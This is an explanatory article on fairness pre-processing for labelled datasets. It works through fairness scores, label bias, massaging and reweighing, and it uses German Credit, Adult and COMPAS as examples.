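# Changing labels and learning representations to make training data fairer, and what this costs in data fidelity

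## Group fairness scores and what pre-processing changes

Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to make that treatment more equal. Much of it concerns models that learn from records of past cases. For example, a bank may train a model on old loans to predict who will repay, and an employer may train one on old job applications. If past decisions were discriminatory, a model trained on them tends to repeat the pattern. Fairness pre-processing methods address this problem by changing the records before training.

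Such records usually form a labelled dataset, a table with one row per person. Most columns hold features, such as savings or length of employment, and one holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, calls a label favourable when it gives the person an advantage, such as a loan or a job. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that divides people into the groups being compared. Which attributes count as sensitive depends on the application.

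Deleting the sensitive column rarely solves the problem, because other columns often carry the same information. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives the example of redlining, where an applicant's neighbourhood stands in for race or class.

### Data, training, outputs

A fairness method can act at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups' approval rates. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

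Practical constraints often determine whether to use pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing. Post-processing suits an organisation that already has a model and does not want to retrain it, while in-processing requires control over the training code. Pre-processing works with any type of model, which Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) count as one of its main advantages in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*.

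Pre-processing also lets one cleaned dataset serve many users. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that collects data about its customers and wants its engineers, sales staff and marketers all to build models on it. If each team handles fairness in its own way, the leadership has to audit every model, and the work grows with each new one. Instead, the leadership can act as a data regulator and set the fairness criterion. A data producer then transforms the data once to meet it, and the data consumers train whatever models they like on the result. In McNamara and colleagues' example, the regulator is a government authority, the producer is a credit bureau and the consumer is a bank. The idea goes back at least to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which describes an impartial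 party preparing the data and vendors building classifiers on it.

The division of roles also deals with a conflict of interest. A bank earns money from accurate predictions and may care little about fairness, so the producer gives it only the cleaned data. McNamara and colleagues proved that checking this data once can limit the unfairness of any model later trained on it. Let e be the lowest error rate, averaged over the two groups, that an adversary could achieve when guessing each person's group from the cleaned data. Then no decision rule that uses only the cleaned data can produce a gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions larger than 1 − 2e. If the adversary can do no better than chance, e is 0.5 and the gap is zero. If e is 0.45, the gap is at most 0.10. However, the producer has to estimate e from a finite sample, and using a weak adversary makes the estimate too high,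 so the data looks safer than it is.

Changing labels does not suit this arrangement well. A bank that loses money on actual defaults has little reason to predict a repayment record someone else has rewritten, so McNamara and colleagues change only the features. The cleaned data must also be useful to consumers for purposes the producer could not list in advance, so it matters a good deal how much of the original data remains.

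### Four scores for a labelled dataset

Y = 1 means the favourable label, S = d is the disadvantaged group and S = a is the other group. The definitions below follow the documentation of AIF360, the toolkit by Bellamy and colleagues.

Base rate = P(Y = 1), or P(Y = 1 | S = s) within group s

Statistical parity difference = P(Y = 1 | S = d) − P(Y = 1 | S = a)

Disparate impact ratio = P(Y = 1 | S = d) / P(Y = 1 | S = a)

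Consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − mᵢ|

In the last formula, n is the number of records, yᵢ is the label of record i, and mᵢ is the average label of its k nearest neighbours, the k records with the most similar features. AIF360 uses k = 5 by default. If a person and four of their five nearest neighbours have good credit, then mᵢ = 0.8 and that person adds 0.2 to the sum.

The difference and the ratio use the same two rates but can give different impressions. Rates of 0.05 and 0.10 differ by 0.05, as do rates of 0.85 and 0.90, but the ratio is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second. Parity means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The common warning threshold of 0.8 for the ratio comes from 1978 US employment guidelines, quoted in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022). Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below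 four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Published figures do not all follow the same conventions. McNamara and colleagues subtract in the opposite direction and report one minus the ratio, so 0 is the fair value for both scores. Zemel and colleagues introduced the consistency score, but their printed formula subtracts the sum of the k neighbours' labels instead of the average. As printed, the formula gives a score of 1/k instead of 1 when everyone in the dataset has the favourable label.

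A uniform dataset, in which every record carries the favourable label, looks perfect under the correct formulas. Both groups have a rate of 1, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1, and consistency is also 1. Yet a model can learn nothing from such data. Of the four scores, only the base rate can show the problem, and only when compared with the base rate before the transformation.

The difference and the ratio measure group fairness, which means that groups receive similar outcomes. Consistency is a rough measure of individual fairness, which means that similar people receive similar treatment. Group fairness can hold without individual fairness. Zemel and colleagues point out that an employer could reach parity among interviewees by deliberately inviting unqualified members of the disadvantaged group and expecting them to fail. Equalised odds, another common criterion, requires equal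 true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. It compares a model's predictions with the labels, so it applies only after training. Hurlin and colleagues report more than twenty fairness definitions in the machine-learning literature, some of which are mathematically incompatible.

### A worked example: German Credit

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The label is good if the borrower kept to the contract and bad otherwise. The usual reading of the data gives these counts by sex, the sensitive attribute.

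| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 201 | 499 | 700 |
| Bad credit | 109 | 191 | 300 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 0.648 | 0.723 | 0.700 |

The statistical parity difference is 0.648 − 0.723 = −0.075, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.648 / 0.723 = 0.897. The counts agree with *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), which reports that 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men are bad customers.

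A ratio of 0.897 is above the 0.8 threshold, but the estimate is imprecise because the groups are small. The standard error of the difference is about 0.032, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.14 to −0.01. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues against comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, because doing so raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

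A worse problem is that some of the people listed as women in the table are men. The original column combines sex with marital status and gives single men the same code as women who are not single, according to the documentation of *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Nobody can now separate the two groups. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) concludes that experiments which extract sex from this dataset are "noisy at best", but *FACROC* (Le Quy et al., 2025) still lists 310 women and 690 men.

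The base rate is also artificial, because the sample's compilers included far more bad loans than the bank's business would have produced. This affects the fairness scores. If bad loans were ten times rarer relative to good ones than in the sample, the same borrowers would give a ratio of about 0.985 and a difference of about −0.015. The sample also leaves out every applicant the bank turned away. German Credit is useful for following the arithmetic of a method, and many published results use it, but it is poor evidence of how women fared with a German bank in the 1970s.

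### Adult and COMPAS

Most of the literature also uses two datasets larger than German Credit. One is Adult, which holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, with an income above $50,000 as the favourable label. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that this cut-off falls at the 76th percentile of incomes overall but at the 89th among women, and that moving it considerably changes both the measured disparities and the effect of fairness methods.

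The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. It contains records that ProPublica journalists compiled on defendants the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The favourable label is no new arrest within two years. An arrest is an imperfect sign of an offence and depends on where the police patrol. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that a processing error had raised the two-year recidivism rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

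Oldfield and colleagues computed all four scores on the untouched versions of the three datasets.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 48,842 | 5,278 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 0.239 | 0.530 | 0.700 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.195 | −0.135 | −0.075 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| Consistency | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.661 |

The figures for Adult and German Credit compare women with men. Studies of COMPAS usually concern race, but the COMPAS figures here probably do not. They fit a comparison by sex better, with men as the disadvantaged group. The base rate, difference and ratio together imply that the better-off group makes up only about a fifth of the records, whereas white defendants make up more than a third of the version Le Quy et al. used.

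Results on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS may not carry over well to other datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German Credit and 30 that used COMPAS, more than for any other dataset. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods on 44 datasets and found that the ranking of the methods varied considerably between datasets. A result on Adult or German Credit can show that a failure is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that failure will happen on other datasets.

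### What a method can alter

Pre-processing methods change different parts of the dataset: the record weights, the labels, the features, or the whole representation. Data fidelity, the closeness of the transformed data to the original, means something different in each case.

Reweighing does the least damage to the data. It gives each record a weight that sets how much the record counts in training, and leaves the table itself unchanged. On German Credit, Oldfield and colleagues found 700 good and 300 bad labels both before and after reweighing, while the fairness ratio, computed with the weights, rose from 0.897 to 1.000. Each record is still true of the person it describes, but the weighted table describes a different population, so fidelity depends on how far the weights are from 1.

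Relabelling keeps the features and changes some of the outcomes. For example, a borrower who defaulted may now be labelled "good". Fidelity depends partly on how many labels changed, in which group, and whether the overall base rate moved. It also depends on which people the method relabelled, because changing the label of a borderline case distorts the link between features and outcome less than changing the label of a clear one.

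Editing features can change the distances between records and the relations between features. The disparate impact remover shifts the values of a feature until the groups have matching distributions, while keeping each person's rank within the group. Small shifts in each column can still add up to an odd record, such as a combination of savings and job history that no real applicant had. Label-based scores can't measure the effect of a method that edits only features, because they depend only on labels and group membership. Oldfield and colleagues found a ratio of 0.897 on German Credit both before and after the remover and took this as a sign that it has little effect on its own, but the ratio would have stayed the same however much the features changed. Any effect would appear in the predictions of a model trained on the edited features. Optimised pre-processing, which edits features and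 labels together under a limit on how much each record may change, does change the ratio, to 0.927.

The most drastic option is to replace the whole record with a representation, a new set of numbers computed from the features. Learned fair representations, the best-known example, describe each person by how close they are to a handful of prototypes. McNamara and colleagues keep their cleaned values in the same range as the original features, so that someone who knows the field can still read them. But many representations have no columns such as savings or age, so nobody can check them cell by cell. For these, fidelity has to mean how much of the original information can be recovered. Pouget and colleagues suggest testing how well a model can reconstruct the original features from the representation, which can be done without knowing in advance how the data will be used.

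## Deciding whether the labels are wrong

Two groups' base rates can differ because of biased recording, unequal conditions in the world, or the way records entered the dataset, so a gap alone does not show that any label is wrong.

In COMPAS, biased recording is a serious possibility because arrests depend on where the police patrol, so two people who behave alike can get different labels. In Adult, the gap reflects unequal conditions. A woman who earned $30,000 in 1994 is correctly labeled low-income, even if discrimination lowered her pay. German Credit has a sampling problem because it leaves out rejected applicants. If the bank held women to a stricter standard than men, the women in the data would be unusually safe borrowers.

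Changing a label makes the record more accurate only when the original recording was biased. Giving a low-paid woman a high-income label makes her record false. Someone may still want to do this, for example to train a model that ignores past discrimination in pay, but that is a policy decision rather than a correction of the data.

Researchers call the recording problem label bias and the sampling problem selection bias. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes a recorded label as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can observe directly, and uses the term label bias when the proxy depends on the sensitive attribute. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it would also count the real income gap in the Adult dataset as label bias. The formal models below use a narrower definition, in which a process changes some true labels at a rate that depends on the person's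 group.

### Two assumptions about what the data shows

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains why data alone cannot show whether labels are wrong. The paper distinguishes the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, from the observed space, which holds the measurements. For instance, a college may care about perseverance but have only a survey score. Since nobody can see the construct space, any claim about how badly the measurements distort it rests on an assumption.

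One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements preserve the differences between people, up to a small error. A college that accepts it will trust test scores and school grades to rank applicants. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, though individuals may differ by any amount.

"We're all equal" can be read as a factual claim or as a policy, and the mathematics is the same for both. The factual claim is that the groups are alike and the measurements are wrong. The policy is that the decision-maker should disregard any difference that exists between the groups by the time of the decision, because it arose for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school.

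Friedler and colleagues proved that equalising outcomes between groups avoids discrimination if "we're all equal" holds. If the groups differ in the construct space, it discriminates against the group that performs better. Under "what you see is what you get", fairness means treating similar people similarly, and equalising outcomes between groups is unfair.

The difference between the two readings of "we're all equal" matters more for relabelling than one would expect from the mathematics. If what you see is what you get, the labels are right and relabelling only adds errors. If "we're all equal" is a factual claim, some labels are wrong and relabelling could fix them. If it is a policy, the new labels may be useful but are not more accurate. Even the factual reading implies only that the groups should have similar base rates, so it can't be used to identify which people have the wrong label.

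### What a learner can recover from biased labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assumed a specific kind of bias and asked whether a learner could overcome it. In their model, the disadvantaged group B makes up a share r of the population. Each group has its own best possible decision rule, and both rules accept the same share of their group and have the same error rate η, so the true base rates are equal. The bias then changes each favourable label in group B to unfavourable with probability ν, regardless of the person's other features.

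Suppose η is 0.2. Of 100 people in group B whom the best rule would accept, 80 truly deserve the favourable label. If ν is 0.4, only 48 of those 80 keep it, so 52 of the 100 now have the unfavourable label. Because that is a majority, an ordinary learner rejects all 100.

A learner can avoid this mistake if it has to satisfy equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates in the two groups. It can then reject everyone in group B only by rejecting everyone in group A too, and that would cost it many errors. When label flips are the only bias, Blum and Stangl's theorem simplifies to the following condition for recovering the best rule:

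1 − 2η − 2rν(1 − η) > 0

If η is 0.2 and group B is a third of the population, this holds for every ν below 1. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also proved that the conditions are still sufficient when the error rate varies from person to person up to a maximum.

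Equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, fails in this model. When the best rule correctly accepts someone whose label was flipped, that counts as a false positive in the biased data, so the rule appears to treat the groups differently.

When label flips are the only bias, Blum and Stangl's model does not imply their claim that requiring equal acceptance rates also fails. Flips don't change the features, so the best rule still accepts the same share of each group. In this case, the first of Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for equal acceptance rates reduces to the inequality above.

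Equal acceptance rates fail under selection bias. If group B has 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and half of the qualified ones never enter the dataset, the remaining 75 records include 25 qualified people. A perfect rule would then accept a third of group B's records, compared with half of group A's. Relabelling group B to match group A's rate would falsely mark 12 or 13 unqualified people as qualified.

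Selection bias can also hide label bias. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is qualified. Suppose group B has 400 people, 100 of them qualified. Two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, which leaves 100 qualified and 100 unqualified. Half of the qualified people are then wrongly given the unfavourable label. Group B now has 50 favourable labels in 200 records, which is a quarter, the same rate as in group A. The statistical parity difference is therefore 0, and reweighing would change nothing.

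The theorem is about decision rules and gives little support for changing individual records. With η at 0.2 and ν at 0.25, 40 of every 100 people whom the best rule would accept have an unfavourable label. Of those labels, 20 are flipped and 20 are genuine, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two kinds. Changing 20 of the 40 at random would restore the correct base rate, but on average it would correct ten errors and create ten new ones, leaving just as many people with the wrong label.

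The model also assumes that data is unlimited and that the chance that a label is flipped does not depend on a person's features. But a biased hiring manager may well reject borderline candidates more often than outstanding ones.

### Accuracy on unbiased labels

Fairness methods usually appear to reduce accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argued in *Unlocking Fairness* that part of this apparent loss comes from testing models on labels with the same bias as the training labels. A model that corrects the bias is then marked wrong for correct predictions that differ from the biased labels.

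To check this, they needed data with both true and biased labels, so they simulated it. In one set of experiments, they generated all the data. In another, they took the COMPAS labels as true, dropped records until the groups had equal base rates, and added biased labels. They compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones, including one trained on reweighed data, and repeated each experiment ten times. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when tested on the biased labels, but they were more accurate when tested on the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

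The result depends on the groups having equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference in base rates in COMPAS, fairness at first reduced accuracy, even on the labels they treated as true. Fairness increased accuracy only once they had added enough label bias.

The experimenters also tested selection bias by holding label bias at 20% and removing more and more favourable cases of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Reweighing and a fairness penalty computed on the training data both overcompensated and treated the other group unfairly. A penalty computed on unlabelled records from the full population kept the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates close to 1. A team that suspects selection bias may therefore gain more from collecting representative records, even without labels, than from changing the labels it has.

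These experiments are somewhat circular, since the simulated truth was fair by construction. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a fair model need not be accurate, since random guessing is also fair. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and the meta-reviewer praised the ideas but found the experimental validation lacking.

*ABCFair* (2024), a later benchmark of fairness methods, supports this. It used a school-performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels lost accuracy on those labels as they became fairer, but gained accuracy on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels. This is only one dataset, but it suggests a team with biased test labels may choose the wrong method.

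### Checking whether label bias could explain a gap

Some datasets are incompatible with a given story about label bias. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, derived a check for the claim that the groups truly have equal base rates and that random flips within each group produced the gap. For each group, let q be the recorded base rate, M₁ the highest rate of favourable labels among people with the same features, and M₀ the highest rate of unfavourable labels. The true base rate must then lie between

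1 − (1 − q)/M₀ and q/M₁

If the intervals for the two groups do not overlap, flips of this kind cannot explain the data.

Their example has 63 men and 37 women with three levels of degree.

| | Men with favourable label | Women with favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (0.71) | 10 of 37 (0.27) |

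For men, M₀ and M₁ are both 1, so the true rate must be 0.71. For women, M₀ is 1 and M₁ is 2/3, so the true rate lies between 0.27 and 0.41. These ranges do not overlap, so label bias alone could not have produced this table if the true base rates were equal.

However, label bias can explain the table under the weaker assumption that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to deserve the favourable label. Favier and colleagues call this assumption "We're All Equal", although Friedler and colleagues use the phrase for equality between whole groups. At every degree level, the women's rate is exactly two thirds of the men's, which is what would happen if a third of the deserving women had lost their favourable label. Correcting that would take five changes and raise the women's rate to 0.41. Making the overall rates for men and women equal would take about 16 changes, so most of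 them would be unjustified even if the bias were real.

The check can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one, because many different patterns of bias usually fit the same data. It also requires that label flips not depend on features, and it needs accurate rates for every combination of features, which real datasets rarely provide.

### A fictitious world without discrimination

Causal methods deal with unequal conditions as well as biased recording. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) is based on a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. This excludes indirect effects too, such as race affecting debt, which in turn affects loan approval. In such a world the groups have equal base rates, and a model trained on its data can satisfy several fairness criteria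 that usually conflict.

To approximate this world, the researchers draw a causal graph of which variables affect which. They then adjust every variable that the sensitive attribute influences, including the label. Roughly, if a Black applicant's debt is at the 70th percentile among Black applicants, they replace it with the debt at the 70th percentile among White applicants.

Leininger and colleagues also propose a test of the approximation. They train a series of models on the original data, increasing the penalty for differences between the groups each time, and evaluate each model on the adjusted test data. In the fictitious world, a larger penalty should improve predictions. If predictions on the adjusted data also improve as the penalty grows, they conclude that the adjustment worked.

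Both adjustment methods passed when tested in 25 simulations, where the researchers could generate the fictitious world directly. Models trained on the original data had an average gap of 0.175 between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. The gap was 0.018 with either adjustment and 0.013 in the true fictitious world.

They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The adjustments reduced the gap in predicted approvals from 0.191 to 0.011 with one method and 0.006 with the other. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random approved case above a random rejected one, barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.712 and 0.713. But the models were tested on different data, so these figures do not show that narrowing the gap left predictive performance intact.

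On real data, passing the test is weak evidence that the transformation changed the right outcomes. The test can reveal remaining differences between groups, but a transformation that equalised the groups by changing the wrong people's outcomes would probably pass too. The method also needs a correct causal graph, as Leininger and colleagues stress, and nobody can verify the graph from the adjusted data. Even a perfect adjustment would describe an imagined world, so a lender who wants to know what an applicant actually owes needs the original figure.

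### Better measurement: the health-risk algorithm

Sometimes the best remedy for label bias is to predict a different outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs and treated high costs as a sign of high need. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

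The cost figures were accurate, and the algorithm predicted them about equally well for both groups, so testing its predictions against the recorded label would have found little wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health. Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

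They also trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Using the number of active chronic conditions as the label instead of cost raised Black patients' share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%, an improvement that required no changes to patients' records.

Favier and colleagues use the case to show why rebalancing labels isn't enough. Unless the right patients' labels change, the data can move even further from the truth. Identifying those patients takes a direct measure of health, not just a target for the group average. The new label may miss undiagnosed conditions in patients who see doctors less often, but it is much closer to what the health system wanted to know.

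### Fair representations do not repair labels

A representation that hides the sensitive attribute can still lead to unfair predictions if the labels are biased. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Representation Learning with Unreliable Labels*, tested this by flipping 10% to 40% of the labels in a way that depended on the group. They compared several neural networks that learn such representations. Their own method also estimates the label each person would have received without bias, assuming that a label is suspect when the sensitive information in the record predicts that label well.

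The table shows their results on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% flipped | Gap | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE, an earlier fair representation | 82.7% | 0.18 | 76.3% | 0.37 |
| VFAE, an earlier fair representation | 82.5% | 0.19 | 77.7% | 0.49 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary classifier on the representation | 82.5% | 0.18 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
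| Zhang and colleagues, estimated labels | 82.7% | 0.17 | 80.9% | 0.19 |

The two rows for Zhang and colleagues' method are the most informative. When 40% of the labels were flipped, an ordinary classifier trained on their representation did badly, while the estimated labels still did well. So the improvement came mainly from estimating the labels, and a data producer who passes on only the representation would lose most of that improvement.

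Success in this experiment meant recovering the original data, which already had a gap of 0.20, rather than reaching parity. The advantage was much smaller on COMPAS. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimated labels reached 66.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.22, compared with 66.3% and 0.22 for FFVAE. The method's assumption also carries a risk, because if the groups truly differ, sensitive information will predict correct labels too, and the method may treat those labels as suspect.

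Another approach is to train on the more trustworthy records and leave the labels unchanged. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) describes a way to choose records less affected by label bias. It uses the predictions of an existing general-purpose model instead of the separate set of clean labels that earlier selection methods needed. The paper reports higher accuracy and faster training than the alternatives. But the general-purpose model may have its own biases, so a team would still need some trustworthy labels to check the selection.

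### Evidence to collect before changing a label

A team should first write down what the label is supposed to mean, who recorded it, and how a person's group could have influenced the recording. It is easy to see how bias could enter a human judgement, such as a hiring decision. If the label records an event, such as a missed repayment, the team needs a more specific explanation. For example, bank staff may have informally given men extra time before recording a default. Without evidence of something like this, the team should leave the defaults in German Credit as recorded.

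The next step is to measure the outcome again for a random sample, using a method the suspected bias could not have affected. For example, reviewers who do not know the applicants' sex could reassess 200 rejected women. If they find 30 wrong rejections, the error rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. The reviewers should also reassess rejected men, because a similar error rate there would point to general carelessness. They should check favourable labels in both groups too, since bias can produce undeserved approvals.

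The team also needs to know how people entered the dataset. It can compare the records with the population the model will serve and find out whether outcomes are missing for people who were turned away. If selection explains the gap, the remedy is to collect the missing cases or weight the existing ones.

Finally, the evidence has to show which labels are wrong. If a review identifies individual errors, the team can correct them. If the team knows only the overall error rate, it can use weights or a training constraint, which leave the individual records intact. Massaging, the best-known relabelling procedure, changes the labels of borderline cases, so the team needs evidence that the errors are concentrated among them before using it. The team should keep the original labels in a separate column. If its real reason for making changes is that conditions in the world are unfair, an audit of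 the labels can't settle the matter, and whoever is responsible for the decisions has to choose the new target openly and within the law.

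## Changing the fewest labels, or changing weights instead

A team that has decided to equalise the groups' base rates can change some labels, or keep every label and change how much each record counts in training. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed the standard procedures for both. They introduced massaging, which changes labels, in 2009, and compared it with reweighing, which changes weights, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). Both procedures remove whatever gap in base rates the data contains, without testing whether the labels are biased.

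### Massaging

Massaging swaps labels in pairs, one from each group.

1. Train a ranker, a model that scores how likely each record is to have the favourable label. Kamiran and Calders used a naive Bayes model and a nearest-neighbour model.
2. List the disadvantaged group's unfavourable records from the highest score down, and the other group's favourable records from the lowest score up.
3. Calculate M, the number of pairs to swap.
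4. Change the first M labels on each list, then train any model on the result.

Let n_d and n_a be the sizes of the disadvantaged group and the other group, n the total, and the gap the other group's base rate minus the disadvantaged group's. Each swap raises one rate by 1/n_d and lowers the other by 1/n_a, so closing the gap takes

M = gap × n_d × n_a / n

For women and men in German Credit, this gives

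M = (499 × 310 − 201 × 690) / 1,000 = 16

The labels of the 16 highest-scoring women with bad credit change to good, and the labels of the 16 lowest-scoring men with good credit change to bad. After these 32 changes, 217 of 310 women and 483 of 690 men are labelled good, so both groups have a base rate of exactly 0.700. The total number of good labels is still 700. When M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves the disadvantaged group very slightly ahead.

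Massaging has to change many more labels when the gap is larger. On Adult, M is about 2,106, so massaging would change nearly 9% of all labels. The number of women labeled high-income would rise from about 1,770 to about 3,875, and more than half of them would actually have low incomes.

The ranker determines whose labels change. Kamiran and Calders want to change labels near the decision boundary, because bias is more likely to have decided close cases and because changing them should reduce accuracy the least. The Relabeller in the ThemisML library also picks labels by their closeness to the boundary, according to *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025). But the top of the women's list is near the boundary only if the ranker separates good from bad credit well. If it makes many mistakes, the list starts with women who had very high scores and defaulted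 anyway. Changing their labels brings the data closer to the ranker's scores, whether or not the original labels were wrong.

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the procedure with ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women were accepted, so M is 1. The procedure swaps the labels of the highest-scoring rejected woman (40%) and the lowest-scoring accepted man (69%), which leaves three acceptances in each group.

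The swap in the example also widens the gap in acceptance rates between natives of the country and non-natives, a side effect the paper does not discuss. The man who loses his acceptance was the only non-native accepted, and the woman who gains one is a native. Before the swap, five of six natives and one of four non-natives were accepted. Afterwards, all six natives and none of the non-natives are accepted. After massaging, a team should therefore also check the base rates of groups it did not set out to equalise.

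### The least that parity can cost

No relabelling method can reach parity without changing a certain number of labels. Let p_d and p_a be the original base rates, q the rate both groups end up with, and c_d and c_a the share of labels changed in each group. Changing one label moves a group's count of favourable labels by one, so a group's rate can't move further than the share of its labels that changed. Therefore

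|p_a − p_d| ≤ |p_a − q| + |q − p_d| ≤ c_a + c_d

The two shares must sum to at least the original gap. Massaging meets this bound exactly. On German Credit, the shares are 16/310 = 0.052 and 16/690 = 0.023, which sum to the original gap of 0.075.

Changing labels only in the smaller group takes the fewest changes, because the bound applies to the sum of the shares, not the number of changed labels, and one label is a larger share of a small group. Promoting 23 women and no men raises the women's rate to 0.7226, against 0.7232 for men. This almost closes the gap with 23 changes instead of 32, but it raises the overall base rate from 0.700 to 0.723. Demoting only men would take about 52 changes and lower the base rate to about 0.648.

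Kamiran and Calders proved the matching result for altering a perfect classifier's predictions to reach parity. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is the gap times the smaller group's share of the population. If the number of favourable predictions has to stay the same, the smallest loss is 2 × (n_d/n) × (n_a/n) × gap. For German Credit, these losses are 2.3 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively.

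They keep the total fixed because favourable outcomes are often limited, as with places at a university. This reason is weaker when the label records repayment, since one borrower's repayment does not prevent another's. Promoting only women would avoid falsely labelling 16 men who repaid their loans as defaulters. However, a lender that trained a model on the changed labels would underestimate how often its borrowers default.

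Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a more general version. If a model gives favourable predictions to both groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must sum to at least the gap in base rates. At least one group's error rate must therefore be at least half that gap. The proof is the one above, with predictions in place of new labels and errors in place of changed labels. If the groups' prediction rates differ, the minimum sum falls by the size of the difference. The theorem applies to every method that produces parity, so it also limits any model trained on a representation that completely hides people's group.

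For real models, though, the bound can be too loose to predict the loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on a version of Adult in which the base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so at parity the two groups' error rates had to sum to at least 0.197. An ordinary network had error rates that summed to 0.275, with a gap of 0.189 in its predictions. They then penalised the network whenever a second network could guess a person's sex from the first one's internal representation. With a moderate penalty, the sum of the errors was 0.295 and the gap was 0.032. With a penalty ten times as large, the sum rose to 0.360 but the gap fell only to 0.028, so most of the extra error came with almost no gain in parity.

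For relabelling, the bound is exact because the original labels start with no changes. But it covers only the number of labels changed, so swapping labels between 16 random women and 16 random men would meet it as well as massaging does.

### Reweighing

Reweighing gives every record a weight that depends only on its group s and its label y:

W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. The formula simplifies to the overall rate of the label divided by its rate within the group. For women with good credit, that is 0.700 / 0.648 = 1.080.

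| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, good credit | 201 | 1.080 | 217 |
| Women, bad credit | 109 | 0.853 | 93 |
| Men, good credit | 499 | 0.968 | 483 |
| Men, bad credit | 191 | 1.084 | 207 |

The weighted counts exactly match those that massaging produces. Massaging moves 32 people into the wrong cell of the table, whereas reweighing leaves everyone in place and changes how much each cell counts, so no label has to be false. The weights are also easy to remove later. Oldfield and colleagues found exact parity after reweighing on Adult and COMPAS as well, with every label count unchanged, while learned fair representations gave all 1,000 German borrowers good credit.

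Adult needs much larger weight adjustments. A woman with a high income gets a weight of about 2.2, so the model learns about this group from relatively few people who each count more than twice.

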